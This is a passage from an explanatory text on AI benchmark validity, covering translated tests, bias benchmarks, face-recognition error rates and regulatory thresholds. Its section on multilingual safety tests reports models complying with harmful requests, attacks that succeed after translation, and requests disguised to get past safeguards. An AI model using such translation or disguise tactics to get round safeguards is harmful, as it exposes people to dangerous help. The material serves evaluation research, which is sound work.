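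Deleting the sensitive questions would not make the test neutral, because it would remove moral scenarios and world religions entirely and leave a test that was 45 per cent science, technology and mathematics. History and law are always tied to a place, so a test without place-specific questions can hardly cover them. Replacing the sensitive questions with local ones would be better, but then scores from two countries would come from different tests. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores on the sensitive questions separately from the rest, which at least lets readers see which kind a model is good at.

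### Does a translated question stay equally hard?

Translation can change a question even if it isn't about any particular culture. Reviewers edited 36.9 per cent of the machine translations they checked for *Global MMLU*, sometimes only to make the wording more natural.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured how much the difficulty of test items changes between languages. They tested about 100 language models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The models answered 250 problems from MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school word problems, in 11 languages: Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The models also answered 400 Global MMLU questions in seven of these languages.

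The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately in each language and compared the difficulty of the same items across languages. If translation changed nothing, the items would have almost the same order of difficulty in every language, with a correlation near 1. The average correlation between two languages was about 0.5 on both MGSM and Global MMLU. On MGSM, it was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. On Global MMLU, the order of difficulty was more consistent across languages for questions in science and medicine than for questions in other fields.

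Dhar and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning, with languages in place of groups of people. Because models do worse overall in some languages, the researchers put all the languages on a common scale, using the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. On that scale, 48 per cent of the other MGSM items and 32 per cent of the other Global MMLU items were significantly harder or easier than in English. For Swahili, the figures were 63 and 69 per cent. Among the items with significant shifts, the average shift was about 38 percentage points, enough to turn an even chance of a correct answer into a chance of 12 or 88 per cent.

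These shifts have fairly little effect on how models rank, since every model tested in Swahili gets the same altered items. When the researchers chose the most informative half of the MGSM items in one language and used them to rank models in another, the typical correlation with the full-test ranking in that second language was 0.95. For Global MMLU, it was 0.88.

Comparing one model's scores in two languages is riskier. If a model gets 70 per cent in English and 55 per cent in Telugu, the gap combines the model's weaker Telugu with any changes in difficulty caused by translating the questions. These changes partly cancel out when some questions become harder and others easier. Dhar and colleagues' method can find the questions that changed most. But like a DIF analysis of a human test, it cannot detect a change that makes every question harder by the same amount, and would attribute that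 change to the language.

An item's difficulty carries over between languages much better than how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, which has an average correlation of about 0.1 between languages. An evaluator who gives more weight to items that separate models sharply would therefore need to calculate new weights for each language.

A shift may have causes other than a translator's mistake. The English problems behind MGSM have been public for years, so a model may have memorised some of the answers in English but have to work them out in Telugu. Larger models may also show smaller shifts, and Dhar and colleagues tested none of the leading systems. Both of their benchmarks began in English, so the results provide little evidence about tests that local people wrote themselves.

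### Weak language or missing knowledge?

A model might answer questions about Nepal badly in Nepali because it lacks knowledge of Nepal or because it handles Nepali poorly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these explanations using about 80 models and 13 languages. They tested the models on culture-free questions from *Global MMLU* and local questions mostly from regional examinations and benchmarks, asking both kinds in English and in the local language.

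They estimated each model's ability with the Rasch model and made two comparisons. The gap between the local language and English on culture-free questions shows how much better the model handles English in general. The same gap on local questions also includes any benefit from asking about a culture in its own language. Subtracting the culture-free gap from the local one should leave that benefit:

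benefit = gap on local questions − gap on culture-free questions

The table gives averages for languages grouped by how much text and other data is available in them. A minus sign means models did better in English.

| Languages | Culture-free questions | Local questions | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
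| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

A gap of −1.22 means that a model with a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly in English has only a 23 per cent chance in Telugu or Nepali. On local questions, the gap nearly closes, and it reverses for the languages with the most data. The benefit was positive in 98 per cent of the model-language combinations that the researchers highlight. They conclude that weak results in a local language come largely from limited command of the language rather than missing cultural knowledge.

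The subtraction assumes that a question is equally hard in every language, which Dhar and colleagues' results make doubtful. The errors would not cancel, because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. Translators put the culture-free questions from English into the local languages, while a language model put the local questions from the local languages into English. If translation makes a question 0.2 units harder, the first gap comes out 0.2 too low and the second 0.2 too high, which adds 0.4 to the benefit. Native speakers threw out poor English translations of the local questions, and translation would have to make questions at least 0.34 units harder to explain the whole effect, but it could still explain part of it.

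The study also measures which language gives better access to the information a model contains, and a model could have very little about Nepal in either language. The researchers excluded models that scored 35 per cent or less on any set of questions, so the results do not cover the models most likely to lack this information. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a low score in Nepali does not prove a model lacks information about Nepal.

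Five models that developers had further trained in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all did better on local questions in that language than in English. This advantage was larger than in general models for the Greek and Polish models, but slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Further training in a language improves a model's command of it more reliably than it increases this advantage.

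For a resident who wants an answer in Nepali, it makes little difference whether the model lacks the knowledge or cannot express it. The distinction matters more to the developer, who has to decide whether to add facts about Nepal or more Nepali text.

### A bias test that rewards careful reading

A test of social bias has to define what a fair answer is. *BBQ* (2021) does this with short stories about two people from different social groups. In the "ambiguous" version, the story leaves out the fact needed to answer the question, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other version adds the missing fact. The 58,492 examples come from templates written around documented stereotypes.

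One test item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype about men, or it may have failed to detect that the story doesn't contain the answer. The test also asks questions with the opposite meaning, which helps separate social bias from a general tendency to prefer certain answers, as *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains.

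Suppose two models answer 100 ambiguous questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot tell" (correct) | 95 | 60 |
| Stereotyped answer | 5 | 20 |
| Opposite answer | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Bias score | 5 | 0 |

Model A follows the stereotype every time it guesses, but it recognises nearly all the trick questions. Model B misses many of them and shows no preference between the groups. Accuracy makes A look far less biased. BBQ also has a bias score, which *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes as running from −100 to 100, with values near zero indicating little bias. For ambiguous questions it is

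bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of the guesses − 1)

This gives 5 for A and 0 for B, so the bias score ranks the two models correctly. But companies more often publish the accuracy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Truong, Koyejo, Meera Desai and others, reports that accuracy is often the only bias result in recent releases of commercial models.

In that study, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. Ai2 also found a link between BBQ and reasoning, and gives the example of a question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. The model has to keep track of who is who as well as avoid a stereotype about age.

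DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, has the same problem as BBQ. It asks models to use details such as race, gender, age and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and gives a worse score if the predictions differ between groups. A model whose predictions reflect actual inequality more accurately may therefore look more biased. A test's design also seems to affect results more than the type of bias it measures does. A model's results for race and gender on one test were more alike than its results for gender on two different tests.

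General ability might explain some of the link between BBQ and reasoning scores, because developers may have improved both at the same time. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability. If it explained the whole link, though, other bias tests should correlate with reasoning scores about as strongly as BBQ does. Those tests often agree poorly with one another, so there is no accepted measure of bias that could settle the question.

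A defender of BBQ could also argue that a model behaves well if it answers "unknown" when the text doesn't give the answer, whatever associations it has learned. That is a good defence for software that answers questions about a document. It is weaker for software that ranks job applicants, because a ranking has to put somebody first and has no "unknown" option.

### Are models less biased in Hindi?

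The bias benchmark BBQ covers stereotypes found in the United States. Some researchers have rebuilt it for a specific culture, as with the Filipino version, but translating it takes less work. If a model then gets a lower bias score in Hindi, people may conclude that it is fairer in Hindi. Kumar (2026) tested whether that conclusion is justified in *Lost in Translation*.

Kumar used 362 English items, of which 200 came from StereoSet (another stereotype test), 125 from BBQ and 37 were new, and machine-translated them into seven languages. Each item has a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped way to continue a text. The score compares how likely a model finds the two:

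score = *p*(stereotyped) / (*p*(stereotyped) + *p*(counter-stereotyped))

Here *p* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens, or word fragments, in the continuation. A score of 0.5 means no preference. Ten models with 7 to 11 billion parameters averaged 0.536 in English, and each scored lower in all seven other languages.

To measure how much scores move for reasons unrelated to language, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had a language model reword 100 of them. A typical model's average moved by 0.008, even though the reworded items were still in English. The drop for Spanish was only 0.007, so it could easily be noise. When Kumar compared the items one by one, the drops of 0.026 to 0.030 for Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording would produce, while those for French, Chinese and Arabic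 were borderline.

Even a real drop does not show that a model is less biased, because a model that scores 0.9 on half of the items and 0.1 on the other half has the same average as a model that scores 0.5 on everything. Kumar found that scores in most of the other languages were about as far from 0.5 as in English, so the preferences were about as strong but had changed direction on many items. A model's scores on the English items correlated at 0.48 with its scores on the reworded versions but at only 0.23 with its scores on the translations.

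The Hindi scores are also not just noise, since they had a correlation of 0.84 with scores on the same items reworded in Hindi by another model. Those rewordings were mild, though, and kept the contrasting words. Bad translation explains little of the drop. Beyond the effect of rewording, the drop was 0.018 for faithful translations and 0.020 for all translations, even though some had obvious errors, such as translating the name Ebony as the wood. A language model judged which translations were faithful, so native speakers might find problems it missed.

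Models may have learned different associations from Hindi text, or an accurately translated sentence may no longer express a stereotype that Hindi speakers recognise. Kumar's data cannot distinguish between these two remaining explanations. The translated items also leave out caste, which may matter more to an Indian user than many of the stereotypes they cover.

A simple mistake in the analysis could also have hidden the drop. One release of StereoSet uses the label 0 for the anti-stereotyped answer, which is easy to read the wrong way round. When Kumar deliberately made that mistake and another labelling error, the English average fell to 0.49 and none of the differences between languages was reliable.

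### Safety tests in translation

Translated safety tests might be expected to show that models are most dangerous in languages with little training data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that this is often wrong. They put harmful requests from a benchmark called MultiJail to models in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. A plain failure rate cannot show why a model complied, so they split the chance of a safe response into parts:

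P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

In this formula, θ is the model's safety in English and δ is the model's own adjustment for the other language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models, and τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in that language. The slope α works as in Epoch's index. Suppose a model responds safely to a request 95 per cent of the time in English. If α is 1, δ is 0, γ is 0.5 and τ is 1, it will respond safely only 81 per cent of the time in the other language. On the formula's scale, two thirds of that fall comes from τ.

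Of the 61 model configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which failed 22.0 per cent of the time in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. Many configurations are the same model with different settings for randomness, so the 22 are not independent examples. But *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also found that whether attacks succeed more often in English or in other languages depends on the model. No HarmBench attack succeeded against Olmo in English, but 13.7 per cent did after translation, while Llama was most vulnerable in English.

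Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it did not understand the requests. They attributed just 2.2 per cent of Grok's responses to incomprehension. After they corrected for it, Grok's failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in the languages with the least data. Overall translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values.

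### Local dangers and local manners

Translated requests can also miss dangers that exist in only one country. In South Korea, many tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit called *jeonse*, and fraudsters forge property records to steal it. An American test is unlikely to include a request for help with this fraud. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers such crimes in ten countries, with one language for each. It has 450 harmful requests per country, disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and 100 everyday requests with a cultural problem hidden in them. In a Turkish example, someone's plans include throwing away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful.

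Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models from early 2026 and 27 local models built for particular countries. They sorted the replies to harmful requests into unsafe replies, proper refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent replies. Among the local models, those that attackers rarely fooled into unsafe replies tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones, and the two rates had a correlation of −0.81.

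Some of that correlation is arithmetic, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, because the three shares add up to 100 per cent. If every model properly refused 30 per cent of the requests, the other two shares would add up to 70 per cent and their correlation would be exactly −1, whatever the models understood. Other results are more convincing. Seven local models gave unsafe replies less than 35 per cent of the time, and four of these gave more irrelevant replies than proper refusals. A buyer who looked only at unsafe rates would have taken CroissantLLM, a French model with a rate of only 8.0 per cent, for one of the safer models, but it did little better than chance on a version of Global MMLU.

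The leading models hardly ever gave irrelevant replies, so irrelevance doesn't explain a low unsafe rate among them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an unsafe rate of 2.8 per cent, was actually refusing.

Resisting attacks and noticing cultural problems are separate strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave unsafe replies to 43.4 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 30.6 per cent for Grok 4.20, but it noticed 76.1 per cent of the cultural problems, compared with Grok's 25.4 per cent. Anyone combining these results into a single safety score would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of failure, such as an offensive gift or a successful fraud.

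Models often miss a cultural taboo in a longer request even when they can identify it in a short question. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the ten leading models recognised the cultural issue 83.2 per cent of the time on average when short questions made it prominent, but only 49.9 per cent of the time when it was a detail in a longer request. A test of cultural facts would have overstated how well the models handle taboos in use.

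Comparisons between the countries are less reliable. The ten leading models gave unsafe replies to 34.5 per cent of the American requests and 57.0 per cent of those from the United Arab Emirates. But each country has its own requests, and no common set links them, so the Emirati requests may be harder. The design also cannot separate the effect of a country from that of its language. For the non-European languages, models detected more cultural problems when the prompts were in English, which suggests that weak command of those languages explains part of the gap.

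The makers of a test for one country still have to choose who represents it. A language model generated candidate cultural problems, and two native speakers per country, all with university degrees, chose among them. The Indian part is entirely in Hindi, so a Tamil speaker in Chennai might find some of the customs in it nearly as foreign as an American would.

### Biased test or real difference?

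BBQ accuracy is the clearest case of a biased instrument when people use it to measure prejudice. Poor reasoning lowers the score even if a model treats both groups alike, and evidence from other benchmarks supports this. A safety score that counts nonsense as a safe reply is similarly biased, in favour of the weakest models. Evaluators can fix the safety score by counting irrelevant replies separately.

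Much of the English advantage on culture-free questions is probably a real difference in ability. It appears in all 13 languages and is smaller for languages with more data, as one would expect if models learn a language from text in it. The size of the gap is uncertain because some items change in translation, and leaked English questions may exaggerate it. Grok's weaker refusals in English also look real, since the researchers read 300 pairs of requests and replies from models with this pattern and confirmed that the English replies gave detailed help.

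Lower stereotype scores in Hindi show that models respond differently to the translated items, but they don't establish whether the models are fairer. Finding that out would require a test of Indian stereotypes written by Indian writers.

MMLU's questions about the United States measure a real difference in knowledge of that country. They bias the score only when someone treats it as a measure of general knowledge, and translating the test into 41 languages makes that mistake more likely.

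## Which people does an average score leave out?

A benchmark score is usually an average over everyone in the test, so it can hide a group for whom the system works badly, even when the benchmark is in the right language and about the right country. Suppose 90 per cent of the test cases come from a group for whom the system has an error rate of 2 per cent, and 10 per cent come from a group for whom the rate is 20 per cent. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per cent, so the developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 96.2 per cent, even though more than half of the errors fall on the smaller group.

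The headline also depends on who is in the test. If *s* is the second group's share of the cases, as a fraction, then

accuracy (%) = 98 − 18*s*

The same system scores 97.8 per cent if the second group supplies 1 per cent of the cases and 89 per cent if it supplies half. A rival with a 4 per cent error rate for both groups scores 96 per cent whatever the mix. The rival scores slightly lower in the original test, but higher once the second group supplies more than a ninth of the cases. A buyer who sees only the original averages could choose the first system for its 0.2-point advantage without knowing that its error rate for the smaller group is five times the rival's.

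To predict the total number of errors, evaluators should test the system on groups of people in the proportions in which they will use it. That mix doesn't help users find out how well the system works for people like them. They need *disaggregated reporting*, which gives results for each group as well as the average.

### Gender Shades

The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. About 80 per cent of the faces in one existing test collection, and 86 per cent in another, had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru made a more balanced collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist helped classify their skin on a six-point scale,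 which the researchers reduced to "lighter" and "darker".

The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column comes from a second audit, which Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published in 2019.

| | Everyone | Lighter men | Darker women | Darker women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.8 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 0.3 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

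Splitting the results by sex alone or skin tone alone would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program misclassified 20.8 per cent of them, compared with 10.7 per cent of all women and 12.9 per cent of all darker-skinned people.

Microsoft and IBM replied to the researchers with promises to improve, and all three companies released new versions within months. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies the first audit had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent, about as bad as the first three companies' original results. This suggests that publishing the results by group put pressure on the companies named. But those companies also knew what the test looked like, so some of their improvement may be limited to portraits like the ones in it.

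Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. Error rates on the first task are a poor guide to error rates on the second, so recognition needs its own tests.

### Face recognition since 2018

NIST, the US standards institute, began publishing such tests in 2019. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting them. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) describes searches of 1.6 million American police photographs. False matches were more common for African American women, though not with every algorithm, and the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. A buyer could therefore often get a fairer product without giving up accuracy.

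NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (results table dated March 2025) compares pairs of good-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold, the similarity score above which two photographs count as a match, so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match. It then measures how far each group's false match rate departs from that figure. Most false matches happen because two people look alike, even in perfect photographs, so better cameras will not remove them.

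Error rates can differ greatly between groups of people. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2025, the best-performing system falsely matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe.

This ratio compares two extremes out of many groups and does not show how common the errors are. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher one would be about 1 in 2,800, which might be tolerable for unlocking a phone. Searching a large database needs a much stricter threshold. If every comparison had a 3 in 100,000 chance of a false match, checking one photograph against 19 million others would produce about 570 false matches.

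The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* defends the industry by pointing out that NIST tests any algorithm a developer submits, and that weak ones are less likely to reach the market. But old algorithms can stay in use for years. Accuracy has also kept improving, and Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors are narrowing. However, vendors can all approach the same average while each still makes more errors for some groups than for others.

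### The British police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from, say, a shop's security camera. They made around 25,000 such searches a month in 2025, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the search software. The Home Office reported that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person was in the database. It added that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results.

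The full results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly recruited through agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images. It balanced these images by race and sex, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches. For another 3,914 the volunteer was not, so any match in those searches was false.

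The second column of the table gives the share of searches that found the right person. The others give the share that returned a false match when the right person was absent.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
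| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false-match rate was 2.7 per cent, which doesn't reflect the rate for either white people or Black women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4 per cent, so even the figure for Black people as a whole is misleading. The rate also varied by age: it was 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

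The Home Office did not say which threshold police used. But the laboratory's searches found the right person 99 per cent of the time only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so police probably used a threshold in the range where the groups differ most. The "over 99 per cent" figure also leaves out every search for someone who is not in the database.

In these results, a supplier could quote any of three false match rates for the same software, depending on how the searches are weighted. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each ethnic group and sex, 34 per cent of searches for an absent person returned a false match. The figure fell to 15 per cent when the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the population of England and Wales, and to 13 per cent when they were weighted to match police arrests.

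A false match harms somebody in the database who looks like the person in the security footage. The wrongly matched person is usually of the same sex and ethnic group, and may become a suspect. In the version weighted by arrests, Black women were about 1 per cent of the people searched for but 9 per cent of the false top matches, while White men were 69 per cent of the people searched for and 29 per cent of the false top matches. The laboratory points out that the choice of whom to search for can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.

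### Who chose the threshold?

The Home Office had the draft findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The public found out in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard only the week before and called the delay "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

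By then the National Police Chiefs' Council had already tried a higher match threshold and dropped it, according to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council raised the threshold after a warning in September 2024. The change greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they had lost useful leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

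The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said that it made the decision "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". This is a serious argument, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free. In the laboratory's table, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than two correct matches in a hundred, but the photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Police often have only a blurred still, which gets a lower similarity score even when the match is right, so a stricter threshold could lose more correct matches in police use.

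The drop from 56 to 14 per cent is in searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong, so some of the lost "leads" were innocent people. To judge the trade-off, the police chiefs needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct and how many of the false ones had led to a police visit. The documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

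Police also relied on human review. Under the rules, a trained operator and an investigator must check every match, and a match is only a lead. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know this, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to CaraComp, they counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14 per cent under the strict threshold, although the count may include searches of other databases.

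A better algorithm could ease the conflict between finding offenders and protecting people who look like them. The Home Office has bought one from another company, Idemia, and a second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that at some settings it is highly accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. The police database used version 5.5 of the old software, while its maker, Cognitec, had reached version 5.9 and told Biometric Update that the upgrades had greatly reduced bias. The government also announced plans for a law on police use of the technology and a new oversight body in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

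### Speech and medicine

Speech recognition has the same weakness. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems got 35 per cent of words wrong for the Black speakers and 19 per cent for the white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors for both groups, at 27 per cent for Black speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers. Its error rate for Black speakers was still higher than the five systems' average for white speakers.

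The Black and white speakers came from different parts of the country, so regional accents could explain some of the gap. Vocabulary explains little of it, because the systems also made about twice as many errors for Black speakers when both groups said identical phrases. All five companies have replaced their software since then, so the figures may not describe today's products.

Medical test sets can leave a group out almost entirely. Many collections of skin photographs, for example, contain few images of dark skin. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues assembled 656 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and in 2022 reported how well three programs told malignant from benign conditions. They scored each program by the chance that it rates a random malignant case as more suspicious than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

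| Program | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Further training on the more varied images closed much of the gap, which suggests that the missing images were a large part of the cause. Newer, more capable systems can have similar faults. In 2025 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported that CheXzero, a program that on average reads chest X-rays about as well as specialists, missed disease more often in some groups of patients, especially Black women.

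### How finely should results be split?

Small groups give uncertain results. With 100 independent cases and a true error rate of 20 per cent, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the measured rate could be anywhere from 12 to 28 per cent. Several photographs of one person add less information than the same number of photographs of different people. The National Physical Laboratory ran about ten searches per volunteer with that person absent from the database, or roughly 590 searches for its 60 Black women. If these searches had been independent, the standard error of the women's measured error rate of 9.9 per cent would have been 1.2 points. The laboratory reports 2.6 points, about what 130 independent searches would give.

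The claim that the software made almost 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white women is unreliable, because the white women's rate of 0.1 per cent has a standard error as large as the rate itself. There is clearly a gap, though, since Black women's true rate is probably between 5 and 15 per cent, far above the white women's.

Uncertainty can also make a system look fairer than it is. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Under this rule, a system is more likely to pass if the test is smaller, because smaller tests can detect only larger differences. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory considered the gaps too small to be significant, although the false-match rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white women. "No significant difference" is reassuring only if the test was large enough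 to detect a difference that matters. The remedy is to recruit more people from the small groups, as *Gender Shades* did.

Evaluators also have to choose which groups to compare, and one choice can reveal a problem that another would hide. The laboratory used the three largest ethnic groups in the population and in arrest records, which is sensible for police work. It combined people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi descent, and its results by ethnicity leave out 24 volunteers of mixed or other backgrounds. NIST sorts people by region of birth, and Buolamwini and Gebru sorted them by skin type.

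It is better to choose the main groups before the test, based on who could be harmed, than to split the results in every possible way. Three ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 24 combinations, with an average of only 16 volunteers in each. And if an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons in which no real difference exists, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. It is therefore better to treat any surprise in the other groups as a reason to collect more data.

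Equal error rates can conflict with other aims, just as rival definitions of a fair admissions test can conflict with each other. At the strictest threshold in the police test, the software made no false matches, but it found the right person 98 per cent of the time for Asian volunteers, 91 per cent for white volunteers and 87 per cent for Black volunteers. If most crimes against Black victims have Black suspects, the software's lower success rate for Black people could harm those victims.

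Setting separate thresholds, such as 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for white men, could bring their false-match rates closer together, at 1.2 and 1.6 per cent. But, as with separate cut-offs in admissions, people with equal scores would be treated differently, and the software would first have to estimate their race and sex from a photograph. A developer can also equalise error rates by making the system worse for the group it serves best, which helps nobody. Each group's error rate therefore matters as well as the gap between them. A system with error rates of 1 and 2 per cent is better for both groups than one with 5 per cent for each.

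## Where do benchmark scores decide what happens to an AI system?

When British police chose a match threshold, they also determined how many innocent people their software would flag. Regulators, buyers and developers make similar choices about whole AI systems. A gate is formal if a written rule says what consequence follows from the evidence, such as an extra legal duty or the loss of a contract. Scores also have informal influence, as when a manager buys the top-ranked system on a leaderboard.

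| Gate | Who decides | What counts as evidence | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on systemic risk | European Commission | Computing power used in training, sometimes benchmarks | 10²⁵ operations |
| Chinese standard for generative AI | The provider, then the regulator | Answers to the provider's own questions | 90% safe answers |
| US federal purchasing | Each agency | The seller's documents | None |
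| US review before release | Director of the National Security Agency | Classified hacking tests | Secret |
| Developers' safety frameworks | The company | Its own tests and judgement | A description in words |
| Utah prescribing pilots | The state | Doctors' decisions | Number of cases reviewed |
| Company purchasing | The buyer | Leaderboards and trials | Whatever the buyer likes |

Only the Chinese gate has a published pass mark for a system's answers.

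### Computing power as a stand-in for ability

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across Europe. These companies must test the models for such dangers, reduce any they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a model can fall into this class in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities" according to suitable technical methods, including benchmarks. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

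Developers often estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and two trillion more tokens would put it over.

The training-compute threshold resembles the high school diploma that Duke Power required, because both measure the amount of training and ability has to be inferred from it. Compute has two advantages over a benchmark score. A developer can calculate it before training ends, and cannot change it by coaching the model on test questions. But a capable model may stay below the threshold, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers.

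The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which serve as a norm group. That group changes every few months, while the 10²⁵ threshold for training compute stays fixed until the Commission amends it. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still be well behind the most advanced models. Its provider may then argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

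Benchmarks matter more when the Commission decides a case individually. Annex XIII, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), lists seven criteria for these decisions. The first three are the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power. Benchmarks and other evaluations are fifth, and the last two criteria concern the model's reach and its number of users. The annex doesn't specify any benchmark, weights or pass mark, so two officials could agree on every figure and still disagree about the decision.

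The law sets a standard for thresholds and benchmarks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, they should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Meeting this standard requires the kind of predictive evidence that psychologists collected for the SAT. Such evidence is much harder to collect for AI, because SAT researchers had hundreds of thousands of college grades to predict, whereas large AI disasters are too rare to supply the same sort of data.

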